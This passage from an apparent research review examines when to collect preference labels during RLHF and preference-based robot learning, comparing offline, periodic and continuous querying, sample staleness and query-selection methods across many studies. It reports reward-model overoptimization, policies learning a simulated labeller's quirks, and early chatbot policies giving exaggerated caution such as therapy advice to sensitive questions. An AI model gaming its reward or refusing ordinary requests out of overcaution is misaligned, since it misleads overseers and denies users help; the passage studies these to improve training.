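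Guo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of new labels in one comparison. They trained another online DPO policy using a reward model that had been trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences beforehand and stayed fixed. Both policies trained on their own fresh responses with the same loss, and both sets of labels derived from PaLM 2-L's preferences. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the policy trained with the reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained with labels that PaLM 2-L gave during training.

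This is the best evidence in the three studies that new labels add something beyond new samples, but it does not show that the reward model failed because its labels were old. A reward model copies its labeller imperfectly even on familiar responses, and the live version also received many more judgements from PaLM 2-L. Refitting the reward model during the run would have helped to separate these causes, but Guo and colleagues considered that too complicated and resource-intensive.

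It is also debatable whether the labels were new in the sense that matters. They were new by PaLM 2-L's standard, since it judged each pair afresh. But Guo and colleagues ultimately wanted to please people, and PaLM 2-L was a fixed model with fixed instructions. No human preferences entered the online run after it began. A frozen general language model can evidently remain a reliable judge for thousands of updates, at least on these tasks. The rising curve is therefore good evidence for having a reliable judge available throughout training, and weaker evidence for continuing to ask people.

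Asking people at this rate would be impractical anyway. Guo and colleagues estimate that a visible change in the policy's behaviour took about 2,000 updates and 256,000 samples, far more than one user could judge.

*AERO* (2026) combines both sources of judgement. Its policy keeps generating new pairs. An ensemble of reward models labels the pairs on which its members largely agree, and the more trusted labeller judges the rest. The trusted labels update both the policy and the reward models, while the ensemble's labels update only the policy, because reward models trained on their own predictions would gradually reinforce their mistakes. Every update can therefore use fresh samples without the trusted labeller having to judge all of them.

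### How old the sampling policy may be

The semi-online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that samples need not come from the latest policy. On AlpacaEval and Math500, refreshing the sampling policy every ten updates (s = 10) worked almost as well as refreshing it every update. The Arena-Hard results are less clear. GPT-4o scored the s = 10 run about seven points below online DPO, while an earlier version of GPT-4 scored the two less than a point apart.

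An interval of 100 updates worked well for mathematics but was unstable for chat. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 updates, so at s = 100 the policy would have seen each prompt about three times before its samples were renewed. Tang and colleagues found a similar tolerance when they shuffled their saved online pairs. A little shuffling did no harm, but enough of it lowered performance.

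Later research on reasoning models examines the same delay, because developers often generate responses on one set of machines and update the policy on another. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of lag. If developers refresh the sampling policy only every few updates, the lag grows until each refresh and then drops. Transferring the new policy and waiting in queues add more lag, which can stay roughly constant. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that allowing a larger lag slows early learning.

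The acceptable lag depends on the algorithm. In the experiments of *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost accuracy when samples lagged by 16 updates and collapsed at 32. With Qwen3-8B, a modified version that controls the direction of its updates reached 53.7% on a set of reasoning tests at a lag of 16, compared with 53.8% for GRPO without lag. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested another method on a smaller Qwen3 model, refreshing the samples at intervals from 8 to 128 updates. Accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% over that range.

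A limit set as a number of updates therefore does not carry over from one method to another. A hundred small updates may change a policy less than ten large ones, and some losses are less sensitive to the change. Online PPL's window of 25 recent policies could be harmless or too wide, depending on how much its policy changes in each round.

With this tolerance, a developer who relies on people can collect labels in batches. The chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues used about 32 prompts per update for 1,500 updates. With s = 10, a team could generate about 320 pairs, have people label them and train for ten updates before generating more. This would be periodic collection at short intervals, with 150 rounds in total. With s = 100, there would be only 15 rounds of about 3,200 pairs each, but the chat runs became unstable at that interval.

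Such a schedule would keep both the samples and the labels recent, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues kept only the samples recent. In their run with s = 10, the responses came from a policy at most ten updates old, but the reward model that scored them was trained before the first update.

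## Asking throughout training while updating the reward model

A designer who wants labels late in training can keep the reward model and refit it as the labels arrive. Christiano and colleagues did this with simulated robots and Atari games. An early language-model project trained a new reward model and a new policy in weekly rounds. Asghari and colleagues later shortened each round to a single update of the reward model and the policy.

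### New models every week

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot project at the AI company Anthropic. Paid workers talked with the latest policies and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly every week, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained new policies against those models.

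A test on the first dataset shows why Bai and colleagues wanted later labels. They split the comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other as a check. The two models agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of labels for high-scoring responses, the kind a well-trained policy produces. The trained policy was a good source of such responses, so they used it to write the next batch.

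The later responses were harder to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of test comparisons from the earliest models, 70% when an early reward model had picked the best of several responses, and 67% for policies trained with reinforcement learning. These late labels should be valuable because the reward model predicts them less accurately, though some of the disagreement must come from near-ties, which people judge inconsistently.

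Workers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to an earlier policy trained on a fixed dataset. But the newer policies were also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies of 52 billion parameters, trained only to be helpful. They fitted the first policy's reward model to about 44,000 comparisons of early responses, and the second's to the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. With all other settings identical, workers clearly preferred the second policy.

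The result deserves weight because few studies of this question use real people and equal numbers of labels. But it mainly concerns what the labels describe. Each policy trained against a frozen reward model, with no new labels during the run, so the experiment supports periodic collection across a series of models but provides little evidence about querying within one run.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so a new weekly batch might have covered a narrower range than the last. To counter this, the team gave workers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

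The other problem was that, to expose weaknesses, the team asked workers to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of the two. Each conversation then continued from the worse reply, so beyond the first turn the labels never showed what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. Many early policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advice to seek therapy. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not have fixed this, because a flat refusal already counted as harmless. The team partly corrected it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask workers for the best response in future.

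Rounds of this kind also work outside chat. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds with an agent that people asked to build towers, such as from particular objects or in a particular place. The first round began with 55,000 episodes from an agent trained by imitation. People judged its behaviour, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those judgements and used it to train a new agent. They then added feedback on the new agent to the dataset and repeated the process. They call this a proof of concept and leave open how best to interleave training with human interaction.

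### What repeated rounds repair

Repeated rounds might prevent overoptimization or only delay it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a reward model of seven billion parameters as a simulated labeller and treating its score as true quality. In each of four rounds, the labeller compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a policy of 410 million parameters trained for 6,000 steps against reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters.

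In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at large KL divergences for policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model. The gap between the learned score and true quality had also narrowed. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

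Wolf and colleagues compared fitting the reward model to the newest batch of labels alone, to a sample of the same size drawn from all batches, and to all the labels. Using all the labels worked best. None of their ways of combining old reward models beat it, though some came close with the larger reward models.

A reward model fitted only to the newest 1,000 labels also prevented the collapse, even though the first-round model had just as many labels. This suggests that the content of the labels mattered, because the newer ones described responses from a trained policy. The advantage of using all the labels is harder to interpret, because by round four that reward model had 4,000 labels and was compared with a first-round model fitted to 1,000, not one fitted to 4,000 labels from a single round.

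Fresh labels did not fix a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in round two and did not recover, with an average true score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety after prolonged training. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result led to steady improvement, but still did not catch up with a full restart.

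Restarting is safe but discards what the policy has learned. Methods like online PPL can't restart, because they adjust one policy from beginning to end. They need labels to arrive before the policy has moved far enough to do lasting damage. In these experiments, the policy had 6,000 steps in which to move that far.

### Four algorithms and one labeller

Asghari and colleagues compared offline, periodic and continuous collection in one set of experiments. They used a version of Google's Gemma with about nine billion parameters and about 200,000 training prompts. The simulated labeller was built on a larger Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on human choices. It also judged the results, which they report as a win rate. This is how often the labeller prefers the trained policy's response to that of the baseline policy, which has had only supervised fine-tuning.

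| Algorithm | When labels arrive | Reward model | Policy | Uses uncertainty to choose pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All before policy training | Fitted once, then frozen | Trained once against it | No |
| Periodic | In large rounds | Reset and refitted to all labels each round | Reset and retrained each round | No |
| Online | In small batches throughout | Adjusted after each batch | Adjusted after each batch | No |
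| Information-directed | In small batches throughout | Adjusted after each batch, with uncertainty estimates | Adjusted after each batch | Yes |

The last two algorithms work in batches of 64 prompts. The policy writes responses, the labeller makes 64 choices, and the reward model takes a step towards predicting them. The policy then takes a step using the updated reward model's scores. A run with 20,000 labels has about 310 batches, so the reward model is never more than one small policy update behind.

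The policy also learns from responses the labeller never sees. It generates 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, and the reward model scores all 1,024. For each prompt, the algorithm pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. It uses each pair in both orders, which gives 256 responses to train on in addition to the labelled ones. Online PPL cannot do this because it has no reward model.

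### Keeping the policy from collapsing

Up-to-date labels do not guarantee that a policy keeps improving. Asghari and colleagues describe "tanking behavior commonly observed in the course of RLHF", in which performance collapses during training. They had to prevent this collapse before online updating could help.

Their policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement-learning algorithms. In outline, each response y to a prompt x changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

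(signal + ε) × gradient of log π(y | x)

Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the signal from the reward model. A positive total makes the response more likely, and a negative total makes it less likely. Suppose the better response in a pair has a signal of 0.4 and the worse one −0.4. With an ε of 0.05, the totals become 0.45 and −0.35. The policy still learns which response is better, but the update favors the better response slightly more strongly than it discourages the worse one.

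Lowering a response's probability is riskier than raising it, because its log-probability cannot rise above 0 but can fall without limit. As with direct methods, the lost probability may also shift to responses that nobody has compared.

It is a little surprising that such a simple change works. In textbook REINFORCE, adding a constant to every signal leaves the average update unchanged, because the extra pushes cancel out when weighted by how often the policy writes each response. The nudge probably matters because actual training differs from this. The extra batch trains only on the extremes among 16 responses, and each step uses a limited sample.

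Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that reinforcement learning was less stable without a critic, and they used a similar remedy. They multiplied negative rewards by a constant below 1, left positive ones unchanged, and report that this made training steadier. With a constant of 0.5, the signals in the example would become 0.4 and −0.2. Their reward model was fixed, so the instability can occur without continuous querying.

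This qualifies the claim that asking throughout training "ensures" sustained improvement. A policy can receive new labels until training ends and still collapse because of how it learns from them. Cho and colleagues update their policy differently, so it may not have this weakness, but continued querying alone would not prevent such a collapse.

### Choosing which pair to ask about

The information-directed algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 alternative scores to measure the reward model's uncertainty. The main score trains the policy. Each alternative score adds the outputs of two small networks to the main score. One network learns from the labels, and the other keeps its random starting values. The fixed networks keep the alternative scores different from one another where there are few labels. All 100 share the main reward model's language processing, so together they increase its size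 by less than 5%.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer one response in a pair to the other. The algorithm asks the labeller about the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

An ensemble of three reward models might have two possible queries to choose between. For the first pair, all three members predict a 50% chance that the labeller will prefer option A. For the second, they predict 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50% both times, so a rule based on the entropy of the average prediction, such as PEBBLE's, rates the two queries equally. The variance across members, however, is zero for the first pair and about 0.11 for the second. An answer about the first pair would settle little, because the members already agree that the labeller could choose either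 option, while an answer about the second would help show which predictions are wrong.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral", so choosing between them reveals something about what the labeller considers correct.

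### How much each change contributes

With information-directed queries, the policy reached a given win rate after fewer than 20,000 labels, while offline training needed more than 200,000 to match it. This tenfold reduction reflects both online updating and better queries.

The win-rate curves partly separate the effect of updating the models during training from the effect of choosing queries by uncertainty. At equal numbers of labels, Asghari and colleagues found that all the alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed version did best. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, says that periodic collection and plain online training help, but neither matches the full method. Updating both models during training therefore improves results even without clever queries, and choosing queries by uncertainty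 improves them further, so the tenfold figure should not be credited to continuous querying alone.

Even the separate steps between the curves combine several changes. Moving from offline to online training gives the labeller newer responses to compare, spreads the labels over the run and keeps the reward model up to date. The periodic algorithm also collects labels on improved responses, but it restarts both models each round, so the gap between its curve and the online curve does not isolate the effect of the query interval either. The last step, from online to information-directed, changes the queries and also computes the reward model's main score with a small two-layer network instead of the single linear layer used by the others. Some of the apparent gain from better queries could therefore come from a more flexible reward model.

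Still, this is stronger support for continuous querying than online PPL's comparison with PEBBLE. Both arrangements use a reward model and the same labeller, prompts and starting model, and the offline baseline collects all its labels before policy training begins. The result also addresses the worry that a policy trained on a continuous schedule will learn its first skills from a poor reward model. With models already trained on language, any such handicap was too small to outweigh the benefit of newer labels.

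### Other evidence on updated reward models

An earlier study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), tested how to choose queries. An agent generated queries one after another while fitting a reward model to the answers. The best version used double Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws two plausible reward models at random from its current uncertainty and builds its query from the response each ranks highest. This version reached high performance with far fewer queries. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that both the uncertainty estimates and the rule for using them were critical.

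*AERO*, from a different group, is the closest to an independent check, though it is not a replication. It updates an ensemble of reward models throughout training but trains the policy with the DPO loss instead of REINFORCE. Each reward model votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt, and only prompts with widely split votes go to the trusted labeller. The threshold for a wide split changes from batch to batch, so nobody has to fix in advance what share of prompts gets a trusted label.

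On models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, *AERO* reached higher win rates than ordinary online DPO for the same number of queries. On the larger model, it stayed ahead over the whole range of 30,000 queries. Both methods ask for preferences throughout training, but online DPO in this test had no reward model to train on the answers. The result suggests that keeping and updating a reward model yields more improvement per label. AERO's lead over SEA, an earlier method that also keeps an ensemble of reward models, was smaller, so much of its advantage over online DPO may come from features it shares with SEA. An additional test on a model with eight billion parameters consisted of only one run.

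Results without a separate reward model are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared two ways of choosing pairs for online DPO on four models with up to seven billion parameters. One chose at random. The other first selected the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference between the scores implied by the policy's probabilities. The second method improved the win rate little, if at all, and made each cycle of querying and updating about 20 times slower.

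This is a useful warning, but it does not contradict Asghari and colleagues. When the implied scores of two responses differ greatly, the policy already favors one of them, so a label that confirms this changes the policy very little. The variance rule instead looks for pairs on which plausible reward models disagree. *Random Is Hard to Beat* shows that one form of active selection fails with a direct method, and acknowledges testing only that form.

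Selecting pairs did help in one fragile case, training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, where runs with random pairs sometimes collapsed. With two of the judges, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 percentage points in the random-pair runs, while it hardly changed with selected pairs. Accuracy varied enormously between the random-pair runs, so the average drop reflects a few severe collapses more than a steady loss.

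### The limits of the tenfold gain

Asghari and colleagues used a simulated labeller instead of people, both to provide preference labels during their experiments and to measure the final policies' win rates. A higher win rate could therefore come from a better policy or from one that has learned the simulator's quirks. This problem affects all four algorithms, since they all trained on the simulator's choices, but it may not affect them equally, because an algorithm that learns the labeller's preferences faster will also learn its mistaken preferences faster. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk in their study of live labels by using human raters and a second model as judges.

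*Random Is Hard to Beat* shows how misleading a weak judge's win rates can be. Policies trained on the choices of DeBERTa, a small language model, often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model, but some lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on general benchmarks. A simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro is much harder to exploit, and nothing suggests that the Gemma policies deteriorated in this way. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the efficiently trained policy solves an arithmetic problem that the offline policy gets wrong. But they chose their examples for being simple and extreme, so these cannot replace an independent test.

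The best-known figure from the paper is a projection. Asghari and colleagues predict that one million labels, used efficiently, would match a billion labels used offline, which would be a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted a curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants that differ between the methods. The policy wins half its comparisons at n = a, and b determines how quickly its loss rate falls as n grows. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many labels halve the loss rate.

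The projected gain depends heavily on the ratio of the efficient method's b to the offline method's b. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match n efficient ones grows as n raised to that ratio. If the gain is ten at 20,000 labels, it reaches 1,000 at one million labels only if the ratio is about 2.2. The gain would be about 230 with a ratio of 1.8, about 70 with a ratio of 1.5, and still ten if the two values were equal. A modest error in fitting the curves could therefore change the projected gain severalfold.

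The projection is also a long extrapolation. One million labels is 50 times the number the efficient method needed to match offline training on 200,000 labels, and one billion is 5,000 times that offline figure. The formula lets both win rates approach 100% and cannot represent a plateau or a decline. The Weekly Salt accepts the measured gain as solid within the simulator but doubts that the projected scaling will hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

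Outside researchers would have trouble repeating the experiment exactly because the labeller is built on a proprietary model. They could substitute another labeller and test whether the four algorithms still rank in the same order. The code for *AERO* is public, which makes its smaller experiments easier to check.

### Why more data sometimes stops helping

Other researchers have found that RLHF benefits little from more data, which may seem at odds with the value of new labels. Hou and colleagues trained GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model, with more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's score rose steadily, but performance on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed.

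However, the added data consisted of prompts, and the reward model stayed fixed. The policy generated new responses during training, but no labeller judged them. The early plateau therefore occurred with fresh samples but an old reward model. One would expect such a plateau if the policy soon learned all it could from that model, and Hou and colleagues suspect inaccuracies in the learned reward.

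The other results fit this explanation. The starting model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with a nine-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, four responses per prompt gave 53.5, and using 16 added only 0.1. Using a better reward model therefore raised the average more than quadrupling the number of responses did. However, the smaller reward model did better on a test of general chat.

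Hou and colleagues found that the reward model got better at picking out good solutions when it learned from more mathematics questions, up to 11,000, or from more solutions to each question. New questions helped more than additional solutions to old ones. They tested the reward model by having it choose among solutions from a fixed policy, so they did not show that a policy trained against it would improve as much. They also collected all the data before policy training, so they did not test the effect of labels collected later.

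One of their findings could limit how far the results of Asghari and colleagues apply to larger models. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy. Updating the reward model might avoid this decline, since it could learn about the stronger policy's responses. Or larger policies may have less to gain, in which case frequent updating would also bring less benefit.

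New prompts can even reduce performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the researchers used 20% or 50% of their newly collected training data instead of 10%. They used a method to select the prompts, and they suggest that good prompts are scarce, so a larger selection includes worse ones. A team that queries people throughout training has to find worthwhile prompts for the later batches too.

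## How to spread a fixed number of queries over training

In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested the timing of queries under a fixed budget. They used PEBBLE and changed only how many queries each feedback session contained.

### Early, even or late

PEBBLE normally asks the same number of queries in every session. Lee and colleagues compared this uniform schedule with a decreasing one, similar to the declining label rate of Christiano and colleagues, and with an increasing one. The size of a session was roughly proportional to

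T / (t + T) for the decreasing schedule, and (T + t) / T for the increasing one,

where t is the current step and T is a constant, which they give as the length of an episode. The first session was twice as large as the uniform schedule's in one case and half as large in the other.

B-Pref's largest budget for its walking robots is 2,000 queries, which the uniform schedule splits into ten sessions of 200. The table shows how the three schedules would divide these queries if each had ten sessions and T were set to use the whole budget.

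| Schedule | First session | Fifth session | Tenth session | Labels after five sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 400 | 181 | 107 | 1,347 |
| Uniform | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Increasing | 100 | 189 | 300 | 722 |

The benchmark covers two walking robots, Walker and Quadruped, with 500 to 2,000 queries, and two robot-arm tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into, with 10,000 or 20,000. Lee and colleagues ran each schedule ten times with a labeller that never made mistakes. They found "no big gain" from the decreasing or increasing schedule in most environments, and considered both less effective than the uniform one. They suggest that adapting the schedule during the run might work better. They report the results as learning curves, so small differences are hard to judge.

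This weakens both the claim that early labels are much more valuable than late ones and the opposite claim. The decreasing schedule should have won clearly if the first were true, and the increasing schedule if the second were. The schedules differ substantially, since in the example one has nearly twice as many labels as the other halfway through.

The three schedules still differ less than stopping early and never stopping do. All three collect labels in several sessions while the policy improves, whereas in the experiment where Christiano and colleagues' agents failed, all the queries were about an untrained policy. If the ten sessions on Walker kept their usual spacing, all three schedules would also end at about step 190,000, and the reward model would stay frozen after that. The result suggests that moving some labels earlier or later matters little as long as every stage of learning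 gets some.

The choice of pairs to label mattered more, at least on Quadruped. Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty again beat choosing at random, but choosing pairs that differed from one another as much as possible did not. Lee and colleagues also tried a labeller that could declare a tie. The uncertain pairs produced more ties than the others, but the agents still learned more from them.

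PEBBLE draws its pairs from stored experience, so a query at step 150,000 may concern something the robot did at step 60,000. An increasing schedule therefore collects more labels late in training, but not necessarily more labels on what the robot does late in training.

### Queries about behaviour the policy has left behind

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed which behaviours the labeller compared, but not the number or timing of the queries. They argue that a query can improve the reward model overall and still do little to improve the current policy. In their illustration, a robot is learning to pick up blocks, but the overseer gives feedback about not hurting people. The reward model improves, but the robot still can't grasp a block.

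They demonstrate the problem with a point that moves across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10). It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the fastest route takes nine diagonal steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. PEBBLE had to learn the task from eight queries, one per session, each comparing two segments of five steps. All versions chose the first pair at random. After that, one kept choosing at random, another chose segments on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and a third chose segments that the agent had just produced.

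The random and disagreement rules mostly picked segments from parts of the plane that the current policy hardly visited. The version that queried recent segments learned much better. Its reward model did not match the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly. Eight labels are too few to learn the reward over the whole plane, and querying recent segments concentrated them where the agent was moving.

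Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound on how wrongly the critic can estimate the value of the current policy's actions:

average error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour, α is the critic's own average error on that behaviour, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.02 per step can add up to 2. Halving the reward model's error on current behaviour halves this figure, but making the model more accurate on behaviour the policy never produces doesn't change it.

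However, the bound concerns how well the critic judges the current policy. To improve, the policy must also find better actions that it now rarely or never takes, and errors on those actions hardly count towards ε. The policy therefore needs some randomness. Performance suffered when Hu and colleagues removed SAC's bonus for varied actions.

Their remedy, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE. First, it picks pairs at random from the latest trajectories, using the last ten on most tasks, whereas their PEBBLE runs used the last 100. Walking and running episodes normally last 1,000 steps, so QPA draws on the last 10,000 steps instead of the last 100,000. Second, it takes half of the critic's training data from the recent trajectories, where the reward model should be most accurate. Third, it cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair and gives them the same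 label. QPA needs one reward model instead of an ensemble and changes about 20 lines of code.

The table gives average results at the end of training. SAC, trained on the true reward, is an upper reference. SURF treats the reward model's most confident predictions as extra labels.

| Task (queries) | SAC, true reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (100) | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
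| Cheetah Run (100) | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Quadruped, walking (1,000) | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Humanoid, standing (10,000) | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Humanoid, standing (5,000) | 503 | 28 | 45 | 79 |
| Drawer Open (3,000), success rate | 91.6% | 58.4% | 47.0% | 65.0% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues list. But each average comes from only five runs, and the runs varied widely. On Drawer Open, QPA led PEBBLE by less than seven percentage points, while the standard deviation was 43 points. QPA also learned more than PEBBLE in a small test on Cheetah Run with 100 answers from two people.

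Hu and colleagues added only the rule about recent trajectories to PEBBLE, and this version clearly outperformed ordinary PEBBLE on Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. Both versions asked the same number of queries at the same steps, so only the source of the queries differed. Much of the benefit of late queries may therefore depend on asking about late behaviour. When the full method drew 20% or 50% of its queries from all past experience, its results got worse.

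On the two Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than SAC with the true reward, but stagnated once the labels ended, roughly 300,000 steps into the run. In separate runs with more labels, spread over all of training, QPA often learned faster than SAC and finished higher on Quadruped's running task. The extra labels alone could explain this, regardless of timing. Still, a plausible reason for the stagnation is that a reward model fitted closely to one stage of learning is inaccurate in the next. If so, asking about the current policy would make each label more useful immediately but make stopping early more harmful.

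### The risk of asking too narrowly

The robot with the blocks also shows a weakness of this remedy. A label about not hurting people doesn't improve the robot's grasp now, but it could matter a great deal when someone first reaches into the workspace. If every query is about the latest behaviour, the robot gets no labels about such harm until it has nearly hurt someone.

The labelled pairs in such a case lack coverage. Pairs have coverage when they represent both what the policy does now and the behaviour it may try later. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods for choosing queries neglect coverage, even though it determines how reliable the reward model is.

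Even when queries continue throughout training, the labels can come to cover a narrower range of behaviour. According to *PB²* (2025), methods that train a single policy show the labeller pairs of increasingly similar behaviours as that policy converges. The reward model then learns from less varied examples, and people answer inconsistently because they can hardly see a difference. *PB²* proposes training a population of policies to give the labeller more varied behaviour to compare.

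Hu and colleagues saw signs of both problems when they varied how many recent trajectories QPA drew on. With fifty, QPA lost its advantage on Quadruped's running task. Reducing the number to five did not always help either, and they suspect the pairs became too alike. Ten was a good compromise for these robots, but the right number depends on how fast the policy changes.

PoLiCER, the method introduced in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also queries current behaviour, but it chooses segments by how likely the current policy would be to produce them rather than simply by age. An old segment can still qualify if the policy would act the same way today. Heo and colleagues found that using only such queries makes the guidance too local. The model overfits to early feedback,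 and the critic then overestimates the value of some actions.

The likely cause is repeated training on the earliest labels. Early in a run there are few labels, all about one stage of unskilled behaviour, and the networks train on them many times before more arrive. Later labels then have to correct a model that has already overfitted to the early ones. To counter this, PoLiCER resets the reward estimator and its critic during training, using the critic's outputs to decide what to reset, so that the networks can learn afresh from a more varied set of labels. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on walking and robot-arm tasks.

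This matters for both schedules, because even in a continuous run the networks have trained longest on the early labels. Later labels may therefore not undo what the networks learned first.

### Labelling once, with a guarantee

A designer can ask every question at once without showing the labeller only the behaviour of an untrained policy. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a careful version of this plan finds a nearly optimal policy under certain assumptions.

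The algorithm first explores without any labels until it can predict what would happen under any policy it might follow. It then chooses pairs of policies, runs each pair once and records the results. The labeller compares all the recordings in a single batch. The algorithm then fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for that model.

The planning step ensures coverage. Zhan and colleagues assume that a list of d known numbers, called features, describes each step of behaviour, and that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. A label then reveals something about the weights of whichever features differ between the two recordings. For a pair whose features differ by x, the algorithm calculates

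uncertainty = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), where Σ = λI + the sum of x xᵀ over the pairs chosen so far

and picks the pair with the highest value. For example, let the features be a robot's speed and height, let λ be 1, and let the two pairs chosen so far differ by 3 in speed and not at all in height. Σ then has the entry 19 for speed and 1 for height. Another pair that differs by 3 in speed has an uncertainty of 3/√19, or about 0.69, while a pair that differs by only 1 in height has an uncertainty of 1. The algorithm picks the second, because nobody has yet compared behaviours of different heights. This choice does not depend on any answer, so all the questions can go out together.

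To get within ε of the best policy, the method needs a number of labels that grows as

κ² d² / ε²

if one leaves out the length of the task, logarithms and constants. Halving the permitted error quadruples the labels. The factor κ depends on r, the largest possible gap in total reward between two behaviours:

κ = 2 + exp(r) + exp(−r)

It is about 5 for r = 1, 150 for r = 5 and 22,000 for r = 10. Going from r = 1 to r = 5 therefore multiplies the required labels by nearly 900. The increase is this large because a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers the better behaviour 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so telling the two gaps apart takes a very large number of answers.

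Zhan and colleagues compare their result with an earlier online algorithm, which collects behaviour and labels together in every round. Its guarantee requires labels in proportion to

(S² A d + κ² d²) / ε²

for an environment with S states and A actions. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 features and κ = 5, the first term is two million and the second is 10,000. Labelling once needs only the second, or about 200 times fewer labels.

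The saving comes from not labelling pairs that are needed only to learn how the environment works, rather than from front-loading itself. The online algorithm asks for a label on every pair it collects, and an online method that left those pairs unlabelled might save just as much. Both formulas are also upper limits on what the algorithms need, so the real gap could be smaller.

Zhan and colleagues name PEBBLE as a practical example of their plan. PEBBLE explores before its first query, but it then asks about new behaviour as the policy improves, so the guarantee for a single round of labels does not apply to it.

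They also offer a way to reduce κ, which is to have the labeller compare two actions in the same state and judge them by their advantage under the best policy. κ then depends on the largest advantage instead of the total reward. In a task where an episode can have a total reward of 10 but no single mistake loses more than 1, κ falls from 22,000 to about 5. The labeller must foresee what the best policy would do next, which is similar to the assumption Hejna and colleagues make about regret.

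### When labels on current behaviour are more informative

The formula for κ describes the worst case, in which the labeller compares very unequal behaviours. A designer can often avoid such pairs by asking about behaviours of similar quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one label carries about the gap between two scores is

p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the first behaviour wins. This is 0.25 for equally good behaviours and about 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so the label on the equal pair is worth about 38 of the others.

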